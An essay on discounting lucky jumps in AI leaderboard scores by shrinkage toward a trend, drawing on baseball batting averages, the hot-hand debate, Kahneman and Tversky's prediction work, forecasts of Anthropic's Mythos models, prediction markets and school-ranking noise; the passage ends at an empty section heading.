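Shrunk estimates in baseball can be checked against later results. Efron and Morris (1975) did this in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, using batting averages from the start of the 1970 season. They wanted an unusually good hitter in the sample, because extreme players are the hardest test for shrinkage, and chose Roberto Clemente, who had batted 45 times by 26 April. They added the other 17 players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats that week or the next. They then predicted each player's average over the rest of the season from those 45 at-bats alone.

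The 18 players had a combined average of .265. For a hitter whose true average is .265, the standard error over 45 at-bats is .066. The 18 early averages had a standard deviation of .070, so luck alone could have produced nearly all the differences between them. Efron and Morris's version of Stein's estimator turned this into a reliability of 0.21. Each prediction was therefore about one-fifth the player's own early average and four-fifths the group's. (They first converted the averages to a scale on which every player's noise is the same size, so the results differ slightly from a direct calculation.)

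| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the converted scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the shrunk ones had 5.01. The shrunk prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players. The group as a whole again hit .265, but a straight line fitted to the 18 pairs of averages has a slope of 0.19, so the players kept about 19% of their early distance from the group average. Efron and Morris had estimated 21% before seeing any of the later results.

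Predicting the group average for every player would have given a total squared error of about 5.7, not much worse than 5.01, so most of the improvement came from ignoring differences between players. A player's own record after 45 at-bats added very little to the prediction.

Clemente was one of the three exceptions. The raw figure was .054 too high for him, and the shrunk one .056 too low. Efron and Morris knew from other years that he was an outstanding hitter, but the formula did not use that information. One of their remedies limited how far any estimate could move from the raw figure. With a loose limit, the prediction for Clemente rose to .334 and the total error fell to about 4.5. A tighter limit raised his prediction to .351, closer still, but the total error rose to about 5.8 because the other extreme scores were also shrunk less, which left more luck in those estimates.

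Thurman Munson's early average of .178 made him look like one of the worst hitters in the sample, but he had the second-best average over the rest of the season. The shrunk prediction was further off for him than for any other player, though the raw prediction was off by twice as much.

Eighteen players are a small sample, and Efron and Morris picked the star on purpose. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (2008), by the statistician Lawrence Brown, uses the earlier part of the 2005 season to predict the later part for the whole of the major leagues. According to Science News' *The Noisy Game of Baseball*, Brown's best method, which also allowed for some players having batted far more often than others, was 40% better than predicting the overall average for everyone. The same comparison gives only about 11% in Efron and Morris's data, where each player had 45 at-bats, much weaker evidence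 of ability than half a season.

The share to discount in baseball therefore can't simply be applied to leaderboards. Google's Carbon had a reliability of about 0.71 on Arena in November 2026, more than three times that of an April batting average. A 50-task test on which the leading models are nearly equal could be as unreliable as the batting averages, in which case its top score would deserve as little trust as Clemente's .400.

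### The hot hand

In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief that basketball players are more likely to make a shot after a hit than after a miss. They asked a hundred fans about an imaginary player who makes half of all shots. On average, the fans expected this player to make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss. The researchers then had 26 players from Cornell University's teams shoot up to 100 times each, from a distance at which each made about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

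They concluded that belief in the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Players and coaches never accepted this, but for three decades most academics did. The argument assumed that a player with no hot hand would shoot equally well after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this assumption is wrong for a short sequence of shots.

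### Three coin flips

Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down each flip that follows a head. Of the eight equally likely sequences, two (TTT and TTH) have no flip to write down. The table shows the other six.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

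The six shares add up to 2½, so their average is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair and each flip is independent.

The cause is that the table gives every sequence equal weight. Across all the sequences, eight flips follow a head, and four of them are heads, which is the expected half. But a run of heads puts several of these flips in one sequence. HHH contributes two heads and still counts as one sequence, the same as THT with its single tail. Averaging the sequences therefore gives too little weight to those where heads follow heads. Miller and Sanjurjo call this streak selection bias and prove that it affects every sequence of finite length, whatever the chance of success.

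The bias shrinks with longer sequences and grows with longer streaks. For 20 flips and a streak of one, the expected share is 47%. For 100 flips and a streak of five, it is 35%. The Cornell experiment compared each player's shots after three hits with the same player's shots after three misses, which roughly doubles the bias. A steady 50% shooter who takes 100 shots should appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players shot slightly better after hits, so the gap between their shooting and chance was much larger than people had thought.

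Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the gap between shooting after hits and after misses for each player's own shooting percentage. Among the 25 players who had both kinds of streak, the average gap rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. After the correction, 19 of the 25 shot better after hits. By comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 percentage points more accurate than the median one.

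Correcting for the bias raised the gap in other experiments too. A repeat with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, found a gap of −2 points. With that few shots, the bias lowers the gap by 20 points, so the corrected figure is about +18. The corrected gap was 8 points in the NBA's annual three-point contest, and 7 and 4 points in two smaller experiments with many more shots per player.

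This reversed the claim that basketball shooting is no streakier than coin flips. It did not settle whether fans overrate the hot hand, and Miller and Sanjurjo think it likely that players and coaches sometimes see a hot hand where there is none.

### How little the shooting data can settle

The corrected evidence depends heavily on one player. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) reanalyzes the Cornell data by shuffling the order of each player's shots many thousands of times and checking how often the shuffled shots look as streaky as the real ones. The shuffled sequences are as short as the real ones and have the same bias, so the bias doesn't affect the comparison. Player 109 missed the first nine shots, made 16 of 17 shortly afterwards, then missed 15 of 18, and finally made 16 in a row. Shuffling that player's shots almost never produced a sequence this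 streaky.

Ritzwoller and Romano ran eight tests on the players as a group, using two measures and streaks of one to four shots. Four tests were significant at the 5% level, but only one was when Player 109 was excluded. So some basketball players are streaky some of the time, but this experiment can't show that streakiness is common.

The Cornell experiment was probably too small to detect a hot hand anyway. Ritzwoller and Romano give what they consider a generous estimate of the real effect, in which half of all players become 3.8 percentage points more accurate after a run of hits and 3.8 points less accurate after a run of misses. That is half the gap in shooting accuracy between NBA players at the lower and upper quartiles. By their formula, an experiment would need about 4,300 shots for an 80% chance of detecting this effect if one hit is enough to start a run, and about 17,000 if it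 takes three. The Cornell players took 2,515 shots, which gives about a one in four chance of detecting it with runs of three.

Because of this weakness, Ritzwoller and Romano argue, the data can neither establish nor rule out a large hot hand. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1971 that people expect small samples to resemble the whole population too closely. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of shuffling tests, calls the hot-hand research one of the main pieces of evidence for that idea. If Ritzwoller and Romano are right, the scholars who called the hot hand a myth also trusted a small sample too much.

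### Opponents who adjust

Games supply far more shots than experiments, but opponents react to the shooter. The 1985 study also covered nine Philadelphia players over 48 home games, and they shot slightly worse after several hits. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that defenders guard a player more closely after a run of hits, and the player may try harder shots. Later studies that partly controlled for defensive pressure and shot distance found that the drop disappeared. The raw percentages had reflected both the shooter's form and the opponents' response to it.

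Baseball teams have less room than basketball teams to respond to a hot player, because batters take turns in a fixed order and the defence can't shift as easily from one to another. Brett Green and Jeffrey Zwiebel, who found clear hot streaks among baseball players, think this explains why streaks show up there and not in basketball games. Baseball teams still respond to a hot batter, and in Green and Zwiebel's data they overreact to the last few attempts.

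Rivals may also respond to a lab that takes the lead by bringing a release forward, spending more on computing power or copying what worked. If they do, the leader's rank will understate how well it is doing, as the Philadelphia players' percentages did. But rival labs can't make the leader's model answer worse the way defenders can make a shooter miss, so the leader's score on a fixed test is a better guide than its rank to whether it is still improving.

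### Counting how often a lab leads again

One way to measure whether labs stay ahead is to find the times each lab led and calculate how often it still led at the next update. On a short record, this has the same bias as the coin-flipper's procedure.

Suppose leads are strongly persistent. A lab that leads has a 70% chance of still leading at the next update, and a lab that doesn't lead has a 30% chance of taking over. A researcher follows many such labs for four updates each, calculates the share of each lab's leads that were followed by another lead, and averages those shares. Working through the 16 possible sequences gives an expected average of 60%. With no persistence, meaning a 50% chance of leading at every update, the expected average would be 40%, and the researcher might conclude that leading makes a lab less likely to lead again.

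In a small example from autumn 2026, first place on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index passed from Anthropic to Google and back between 27 October and 18 November, and Anthropic then kept it through two more releases. After the first update there were four more. Anthropic was leading before three of them and kept the lead in two, or 67%. Google was leading before the other one and lost the lead, so its share is 0%. The average of the two labs' shares is 33%, but the leader kept first place in two of the four updates overall, which is 50%.

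The second way of counting is correct because it treats each update as one observation and records only whether the previous leader is still first, which gives a long run in first place its full weight. The fund scorecards avoid the bias in the same way, by counting all the top funds together. Neither method can show much with four updates. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formula, even persistence as strong as 70% against 30% takes about 39 updates to detect with 80% probability, and those updates have to come from a period when the labs' relative strength did not change for other reasons.

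The choice of when to start counting can also push the figure the other way. If someone starts counting because a lab has just led several times in a row, including that run will inflate the estimate of the lab's persistence. The count should begin at a date fixed in advance or leave out the run that prompted it.

### Where athletes and models differ

Baseball's year-to-year correlations partly reflect real changes in players, who age, get hurt and learn between seasons. A released model doesn't tire, age or lose confidence, so using those correlations would discount its score too heavily, as using the fund figures would.

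Nothing like the hot hand occurs within a benchmark test. The model normally starts each task with no memory of the one before, so ten right answers in a row mean only that ten tasks it could solve came one after another.

A player's next season, like a fund's next year, corresponds more closely to a lab's next model. But an athlete plays a whole season against much the same opponents before the next one begins, while Google released Carbon when Argon was still collecting votes.

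## How a forecaster can discount a jump

Models, funds and athletes need different discounts, so a forecaster has to work out the right one for each case. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a way to do this for experts who predict any uncertain quantity. In their example, an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor thinks they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough figure for the correlation between the editor's predictions and sales. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

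This is the shrinkage rule, with the editor's own record in place of a test's reliability. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. Adapted to leaderboards, it has six steps:

1. Turn the change of rank into a gap in score, with an interval.
2. Choose the reference mean, normally a trend line, and measure the excess over it.
3. Estimate persistence from retests on the same kind of leaderboard.
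4. Subtract the luck gained by choosing among versions or settings, and multiply what is left by the persistence.
5. Put a wide range around the result.
6. Update when a second, independent evaluation arrives.

### From a rank to a discounted score

A change of rank can reflect such a small difference in score that a forecaster has almost nothing to discount. On Arena in the week to 22 November 2026, two points separated seventh place from tenth, according to IT之家. Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place that week with a margin of ±9, so its lead over tenth place was less than a quarter of its margin. A week earlier, Carbon had entered in first place four points above Argon, and IT之家 counted the two as joint leaders.

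Forecasters normally discount a new release's score toward the trend line's value on the release date. If the line is out of date, ordinary progress looks like a jump. The best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. After a year, a reasoning model exactly on its own trend would score 8 points above the slower line.

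Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad group of past cases gives a better estimate of the spread, while a narrow group resembles the new case more closely. A forecaster can ease this tradeoff by choosing a unit that makes varied cases easier to compare. For example, development projects in different industries are easier to compare by percentage cost overrun than by cost. Similarly, measuring AI labs' jumps in months ahead of trend puts different labs and indexes on one scale.

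The persistence to start from depends on what the forecaster expects to happen next.

| Next measurement | Starting persistence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new questions of the same kind, large gap | about 1 | new ImageNet test |
| Same model, later votes on Arena's front-end leaderboard | 0.8 | five newcomers over two months |
| Same model, more votes after an early Arena rating | 0.7 | Carbon's margin of error |
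| Same model, a different benchmark, among leading models only | 0.2 or less | invented figures that match typical benchmark correlations |
| The lab's next model | 0.5 | a guess, for want of retest data |

The subtraction in the fourth step corrects for unpublished results. If the 27 private Meta models that Singh and colleagues counted on Arena were equally good, publishing the best score would have added about ten points of luck. Ordinary shrinkage removes too little of that luck, because versions of one model differ from each other much less than the public models do.

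Picking the best of several settings can also inflate a score, on a smaller scale. Two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". If four settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about one standard error too high on average. The inflation would be smaller if the settings were tested on the same tasks.

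The range should be wider than feels natural. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. They suggested computing the range instead, by taking the range for all comparable cases and multiplying its width by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, and 0.5 by 13%.

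### Mythos Preview in April 2026

By mid-April, Anthropic had published both numbers a forecaster needed for the next top model. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line on Anthropic's index, and that line rose 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 a month. Without any discount, this put Anthropic 5.1 months ahead of its trend.

| Persistence | Expected excess of the next top model | Months ahead of the old trend | When the lab should pass Mythos Preview's score |
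|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 points | 1.3 | early August |
| 0.5 | 2.9 points | 2.6 | late June |
| 0.9 | 5.2 points | 4.6 | late April |

The choice of row depends on how far models' true scores stray from the line compared with the noise in their measured scores. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for four leading models, from o1-mini to o3, were 2.8 to 5.1 points wide, which implies noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.5 points. Anthropic's error bars for Mythos Preview were large, so 2 points was a reasonable guess for its standard deviation. With that much noise, a persistence of 0.25 means that true scores typically stray from the line by 1.2 points, 0.5 means 2 points, and 0.9 means 6 points.

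Anthropic's earlier models had stayed close to the line, which favoured a low figure. But Mythos Preview was the first of a larger class, so its predecessors were weak evidence of how far it could be from the line, and that favoured a higher figure.

With 2 points of noise, a 90% range for the next model's measured excess extends about 4 points above and below the forecast in every row. For the middle forecast, the range runs from 1 point below the old line to 7 points above it. Four points is three and a half months of progress, and the range is wider than the differences between the three forecasts.

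These rows also assume that the next model inherits all of the real excess. If it inherits only 80%, a persistence of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

A persistence between 0 and 1 cannot allow for the possibility that the lab had sped up, because at most the original 5.8 points can last. A forecaster can deal with this by giving weight to several explanations. Anthropic gives slope ratios of 1.86 and 4.3, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card, lists one of about 2.0, with the break at Sonnet 4.5. The 2.0 is close to the 1.86, and both are based on more models after the break than the 4.3 is.

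Suppose the forecaster gave a 40% chance to a persistence of 0.25, 40% to 0.9, and 20% to a slope 1.86 times the old one. By October the lab would be 1.5, 5.2 or 11.6 points above the old line, for a weighted average of 5.0 points. Without the faster slope, the average would be 3.3. The weights are invented, but this example shows how a modest chance of a faster trend can cancel most of the discount.

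### What later models showed

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview in METR's tests. At the old slope, Anthropic could have matched Mythos Preview's score by that date only if at least 60% of the excess had lasted. The lowest forecast was therefore too pessimistic, and the middle one was slightly too pessimistic.

Anthropic's best models were roughly 7 to 8.5 points above the old line in June and 10 to 12 points above it in October, depending on which of two ways is used to fit METR's October graph. The June excess is just outside the range forecast with a persistence of 0.5 and well inside the range forecast with 0.9. By October the excess was about twice its April size, so only the forecast with a faster slope came close.

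The published scores could easily have misled someone checking the forecast. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on 1 September. The newsletter article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had estimated Mythos Preview's score at about 161 from the April graph. That looks like a gain of one point in nearly five months, when the old trend alone would have added 5.5. Someone comparing the two scores would conclude that only about a fifth of the excess had lasted.

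But Anthropic had changed the scale in between. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the April card mistakenly set the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the original, at 130 points, and Anthropic fixed this in the Opus 4.7 card. When Anthropic compared its models on one scale, it found Mythos 5.1 above the historical line and roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview.

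The 95% interval for that score was 158.20 to 169.00, a range equal to about nine and a half months of progress at the old rate. One such score isn't enough to distinguish a persistence of 0.25 from one of 0.9.

Epoch AI, which is outside the company, provided a second evaluation of the April model. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* found Mythos Preview only slightly ahead of trend in the average number of steps completed in a simulated network attack run by the UK AI Security Institute, and GPT-5.5 almost exactly tied it. That test left little room to improve, since Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt.

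If a second measurement is independent and as noisy as the first, averaging the two raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67. A second result that also showed a five-month lead would raise the forecast from 2.6 months to 3.4, while one that showed a one-month lead would lower it to 2.0. The cybersecurity results should change the forecast less because they cover one skill, and the lead may differ in others.

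Outside evaluators don't always take new measurements. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR's judgment was independent, but any error in Anthropic's scores would have carried over into it.

### Why people discount too little

Most people don't apply the discount, even if they are trained in statistics. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 108 psychology graduate students that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that each score was a true score plus random error. They asked each student for an upper and a lower bound on the person's true score, each with 95% confidence. If the test's reliability is 0.9 and the average is 100, the range between the bounds should centre on 136. But 73 of the students centred it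 on 140, and 11 centred it above 140.

Another experiment helps explain why. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grade averages from a percentile score. One group was told that the score was the student's percentile in grades, so they only had to convert it. A second group was told that it came from a test of mental concentration, on which a student's results could vary a lot with sleep and mood. The second group should have made much less extreme predictions, but its predictions were almost identical to the first group's. A third group, told that the score measured sense of humour, made less extreme predictions, but they were still too extreme.

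People in these experiments discounted a measure that seemed to be about something else, but ignored the noise in a measure that seemed to be about the right thing. A leaderboard score looks like a direct measure of how good a model is, so forecasters may make the mistake of ignoring its noise.

Israeli army officers who assessed candidates for officer training knew that such assessments had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with later grades, but they did not moderate their predictions enough. At a correlation of 0.3, their predictions should have been less than a third as spread out as the actual grades. Instead, they predicted almost exactly as many candidates at each grade as later earned it, except that they predicted too few failures.

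When people do notice regression, they tend to invent a cause for it. The instructors at a flight school had followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-executed manoeuvre. They reported that pilots praised for a difficult manoeuvre usually did worse on the next try, and concluded that praise was harmful. Kahneman and Tversky explained that an exceptionally good manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next is likely to be worse whatever the instructor says. For the same reason, pilots tend to improve after criticism, so instructors wrongly conclude from experience that criticism works and praise doesn't. The graduate students heard this story too, and none suggested regression as the explanation.

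If a company's leaderboard rank falls after a record score, commentators can always find a cause, such as a rushed release or a talented researcher leaving. The cause may be real, but the forecaster should first estimate how far the score would have fallen without it.

An undiscounted forecast can go badly wrong within months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* worked through one such forecast, but said that it was unlikely and that the Mythos Preview jump was probably an outlier. It assumed a speed-up of about three, midway between Anthropic's lowest and highest slope ratios, and inferred that the 50% time horizon of the best models would double every month. Seven doublings from an estimated 87 hours would bring it to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of full-time work. METR's November update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which gives about two doublings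 in seven months.

The starting point of 87 hours was probably too high as well, since it is above METR's measured interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the relation between index scores and measured time horizons to estimate about 40 hours for the same model.

### The opposite mistake

Kahneman and Tversky argued that regression was inevitable at the flight school because performance varies by chance and pilots improve slowly from one manoeuvre to the next. But AI labs improve quickly from one model to the next. In the two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the old trend alone would have added 2.3 points, slightly more than the noise assumed above. Even after a lucky score, a lab's next model will therefore often score higher, and a forecaster who discounts towards the average of past models will underestimate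 the next model's score.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, underestimated the speed of AI progress in 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's October assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In forecasts the group had published less than three months before, the most aggressive version of its model, built on Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave a speed-up that large by November a less than 4% chance.

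The group had not shrunk a leaderboard score, so this is only indirect evidence about the procedure here. But the effect is the same as discounting a jump too much and giving too narrow a range. One 4% event doesn't prove the forecasting was bad, since a forecaster who makes 25 such forecasts should expect one to happen. It matters more that even the version most open to rapid progress gave it such a low probability.

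Lifland and colleagues then changed their forecasts substantially. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. The whole group now expects this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and they named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

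A forecaster could ask whether the group over-corrected. One of its methods kept only the model runs in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026, and their median date was February 2027. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3, so 1.7 is a noisy estimate. Runs with smaller speed-ups were far more common in the original model, so giving them some weight would push the date back. The date also moved later when the group added a requirement that the speed-up be 1.2 in May. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

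However, the reason to give those slower runs weight comes from a model that had just failed. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. It is unclear how far a forecaster should shrink towards a forecast they no longer trust.

Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that forecasters who shrink their predictions toward the mean almost never foresee an exceptional outcome. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. This justifies discounting the central estimate. The range can still extend high enough to include an exceptional outcome, but the August forecast's range did not.

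### Markets on the leader

Prediction markets might show how forecasters treat rank changes when money is at stake. Traders on exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Both exchanges run markets on the "best AI model", which the market comparison site DeFi Rate defines as the model ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard at a set time. Kalshi's contracts name a model, while Polymarket's December market names a company. When Google's Carbon replaced Argon at the top of Arena in the autumn, a bet on Argon would have lost but a bet on Google would have won.

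The Kalshi market described in 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) uses a different leaderboard and pays out on which company leads LiveBench's coding average on 31 December 2026. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 83.94. Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents. A panel of eight, described in the article as experts, gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought the most likely upset was a new model in OpenAI's Codex programming line.

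The panel discounted the lead much more than the traders did. LiveBench's coding test has 128 tasks, so a score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, and a two-point lead could easily be luck. But the contract pays on the published table, so a lucky score still counts until LiveBench rewrites its questions, as it does periodically. New models released over the four months were a greater risk to Anthropic. The contract has not yet paid out, so neither forecast can be scored yet.

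Polymarket prices on 13 October, reported by 商傳媒, implied a 70% chance that Google would lead Arena at the end of the month, against 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and under 1% for OpenAI. Argon led Arena by 18 points that week, too much for vote noise to explain, so the 30% chance that Google would not lead presumably came mostly from the risk of a new release. Traders had raised Meta only from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models. Google models were first in Arena's mid-October and mid-November tables, so Google almost certainly led at the end of October too, as traders expected. Muse Wonder was third in mid-November, so traders were right to react only slightly to its launch.

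One correct favourite is very little evidence of calibration, which means that events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Measuring that share to within ten points either way would take about 80 settled markets priced near 70%, or almost seven years of monthly contracts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a large study of calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket, doesn't show how well leaderboard markets are calibrated. It groups technology launches with celebrity events and internet memes under "Other", a category that makes up 42.5% of its Polymarket markets, and it compares the two exchanges only in categories with enough data. It is still unknown whether traders on leaderboard markets discount too much or too little.

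### What should change the discount

A jump on a benchmark with more tasks needs a smaller discount because luck affects the scores less. If the noise variance equals the variance of the true differences between models, the reliability is 0.5. With four times as many tasks, the noise variance falls to a quarter and the reliability rises to 0.8. Adding tasks reduces only the luck that comes from the choice of questions.

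Agreement among several benchmarks predicts general ability better than adding tasks to one benchmark, because the model's particular advantage on that benchmark would remain however many tasks were added. In the invented figures behind the table's fourth row, two benchmarks have a correlation of only 0.16 among the leading models, but an average over ten such benchmarks has a reliability of 0.66, and one over forty has 0.88. The benchmarks have to be different enough, though, because a model would have much the same advantage on ten tests of multiple-choice science questions.

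A forecaster can discount a jump less when it appears on private tests kept by someone other than the lab. Anthropic's index consists mostly of its own private benchmarks, which other companies can't train on but Anthropic might. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more for its internal tests, which would inflate its index compared with Epoch AI's. Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the scores to the public scale, where the jump looked less impressive. The article pointed out that the converted score for Claude 3 Opus didn't match the public one, so his conversion is weak evidence too.

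Knowing the cause of a jump can change both how much to discount it and the shape of the forecast. If a lab has used a much larger training run, a big departure from the old trend is more plausible even before the score is known. If the typical true departure is 4 points instead of 2, with 2 points of noise, the reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the forecast for Mythos Preview's excess rises from 2.9 points to 4.6. The next model of that size should keep the gain, but a one-off increase in size doesn't make the trend steeper.

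A new training method that the lab can reuse also carries over to later models and may lead to further improvements. Anthropic credited its researchers with the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview but withheld the details. A forecaster in April therefore had a reason to raise the persistence above 0.5 but could not check how strong that reason was.

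## How governments should act on a jump

For a forecaster, guessing two points too high is about as bad as guessing two points too low, so it makes sense to publish the best single estimate. Governments usually lose more from one kind of mistake than the other. A ministry that pays extra for a model whose lead was luck wastes some money, but if it ignores a real jump in a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, the harm may be far greater and can't be undone. Two officials making different decisions can therefore agree on how much of a score is luck and both be right to respond in opposite ways.

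### How sure a government has to be

Take an action that pays off only if a jump is real. Let a be the cost of acting on a jump that turns out to be luck, and b the loss from ignoring a real one. If p is the chance that the jump is real, acting costs (1 − p) × a on average and doing nothing costs p × b. Acting is cheaper when

p > a / (a + b).

| Decision | Cost of acting on luck (a) | Cost of ignoring a real jump (b) | Act if the chance exceeds |
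|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a department to the new model | $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Subsidise the lab as the national leader | $30 million | $10 million | 75% |
| Hold the model back for a month of safety tests | $50 million | $1 billion | 4.8% |

These costs are invented, but the $1 billion figure comes from a draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Anthropic circulated the bill in October 2026, and it would let the government block a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

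In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview had a measured lead of 5.8 points over Anthropic's old trend line. The middle forecast, which uses a persistence of 0.5, shrank that lead to 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Suppose all three decisions depend on whether a model is truly at least 5 points above the line. Mythos Preview has about a 7% chance of that, so an official should keep the department's current supplier and refuse the subsidy, but hold the model back for tests.

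Under the same rule, an official with a 50% threshold should check whether the shrunken estimate of 2.9 exceeds 5. An official with a 4.8% threshold should check whether the figure 1.67 standard deviations above that estimate, about 5.3, exceeds 5. Using the raw score of 5.8 would give a similar answer here, but only by coincidence. A model that measured one point below the line of 5 would have an upper end almost two points above it, and the raw score would not show this.

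The 7% chance depends heavily on the persistence. At 0.25 the chance is about one in 5,000, and at 0.9 it is about 55%. An official who gives those two values equal weight should average the chances, which gives 27%. Calculating a single chance from a middle persistence would understate the danger, because nearly all the risk comes from the case where the jump lasts.

The other uncertain number is b, because a dangerous ability doesn't always lead to a disaster. If it led to the billion-dollar harm one time in ten, the expected loss would be $100 million, and the threshold for a month of tests would rise from 4.8% to 33%. People who agree about a model's score can therefore still disagree about holding it back, because they disagree about how often ability leads to harm. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft would raise the threshold much further. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic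 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

### What school rankings taught

In the 1990s, several American states began giving money to schools whose average test scores rose from one year to the next and intervening in those that did badly. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, the economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger (2002) used North Carolina's records to work out how much of the yearly change in scores was noise.

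Kane and Staiger's method needs only three years of averages and treats a school's score as a lasting level plus one year's luck. A lucky year raises this year's change and lowers next year's by the same amount, so successive changes tend to move in opposite directions. If the lasting level never moved, the correlation between one change and the next would be −0.5. If there were no luck, and real changes in one year did not predict those in the next, it would be zero. Doubling the correlation and dropping the minus sign gives the share of the variance in yearly changes that comes from luck, so a correlation of −0.4 would mean 80%. Kane and Staiger found that more than half of this variance was temporary in a typical school.

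Part of the reason is school size. A typical elementary school had about 68 pupils in a grade, and the 95% interval for its average ran from roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools of that size. Small schools had noisier averages, so they were more likely to rank near the top or bottom. More than a quarter of the smallest tenth of schools made the state's list of its 25 best at least once within a few years, against about 1% of the largest tenth. A government that rewards whichever lab records the largest jump on any benchmark will favour jumps on short benchmarks in the same way.

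Chile's government made a related mistake when it judged a programme for weak schools. From 1990 its P-900 programme gave low-scoring schools building repairs, classroom materials, teacher workshops and extra tutoring. Officials chose schools whose 1988 average score fell below a regional cutoff. The chosen schools' scores then rose much faster than those of other schools, and the programme won a good reputation.

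Kenneth Chay, Patrick McEwan and Miguel Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores to Rank Schools*, showed that much of the rise in scores would have happened without the programme. Some schools had fallen below the cutoff because they had an unlucky year in 1988, and their scores recovered without help. To separate this recovery from the programme's effect, the economists compared schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it. Both groups had nearly the same score in 1988 and so the same expected recovery, but only the schools below the cutoff got the programme. The comparison showed no clear benefit by 1990 and a gain of about two points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, by 1992, which was much less than people had believed.

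A subsidy to a lab that has just slipped down a leaderboard would look successful for the same reason. Chay and colleagues had hundreds of schools near the cutoff, whereas a government would have two or three labs. It could compare the subsidised lab with its rivals, but it would be unlikely to find an unsubsidised rival that had slipped by the same amount.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

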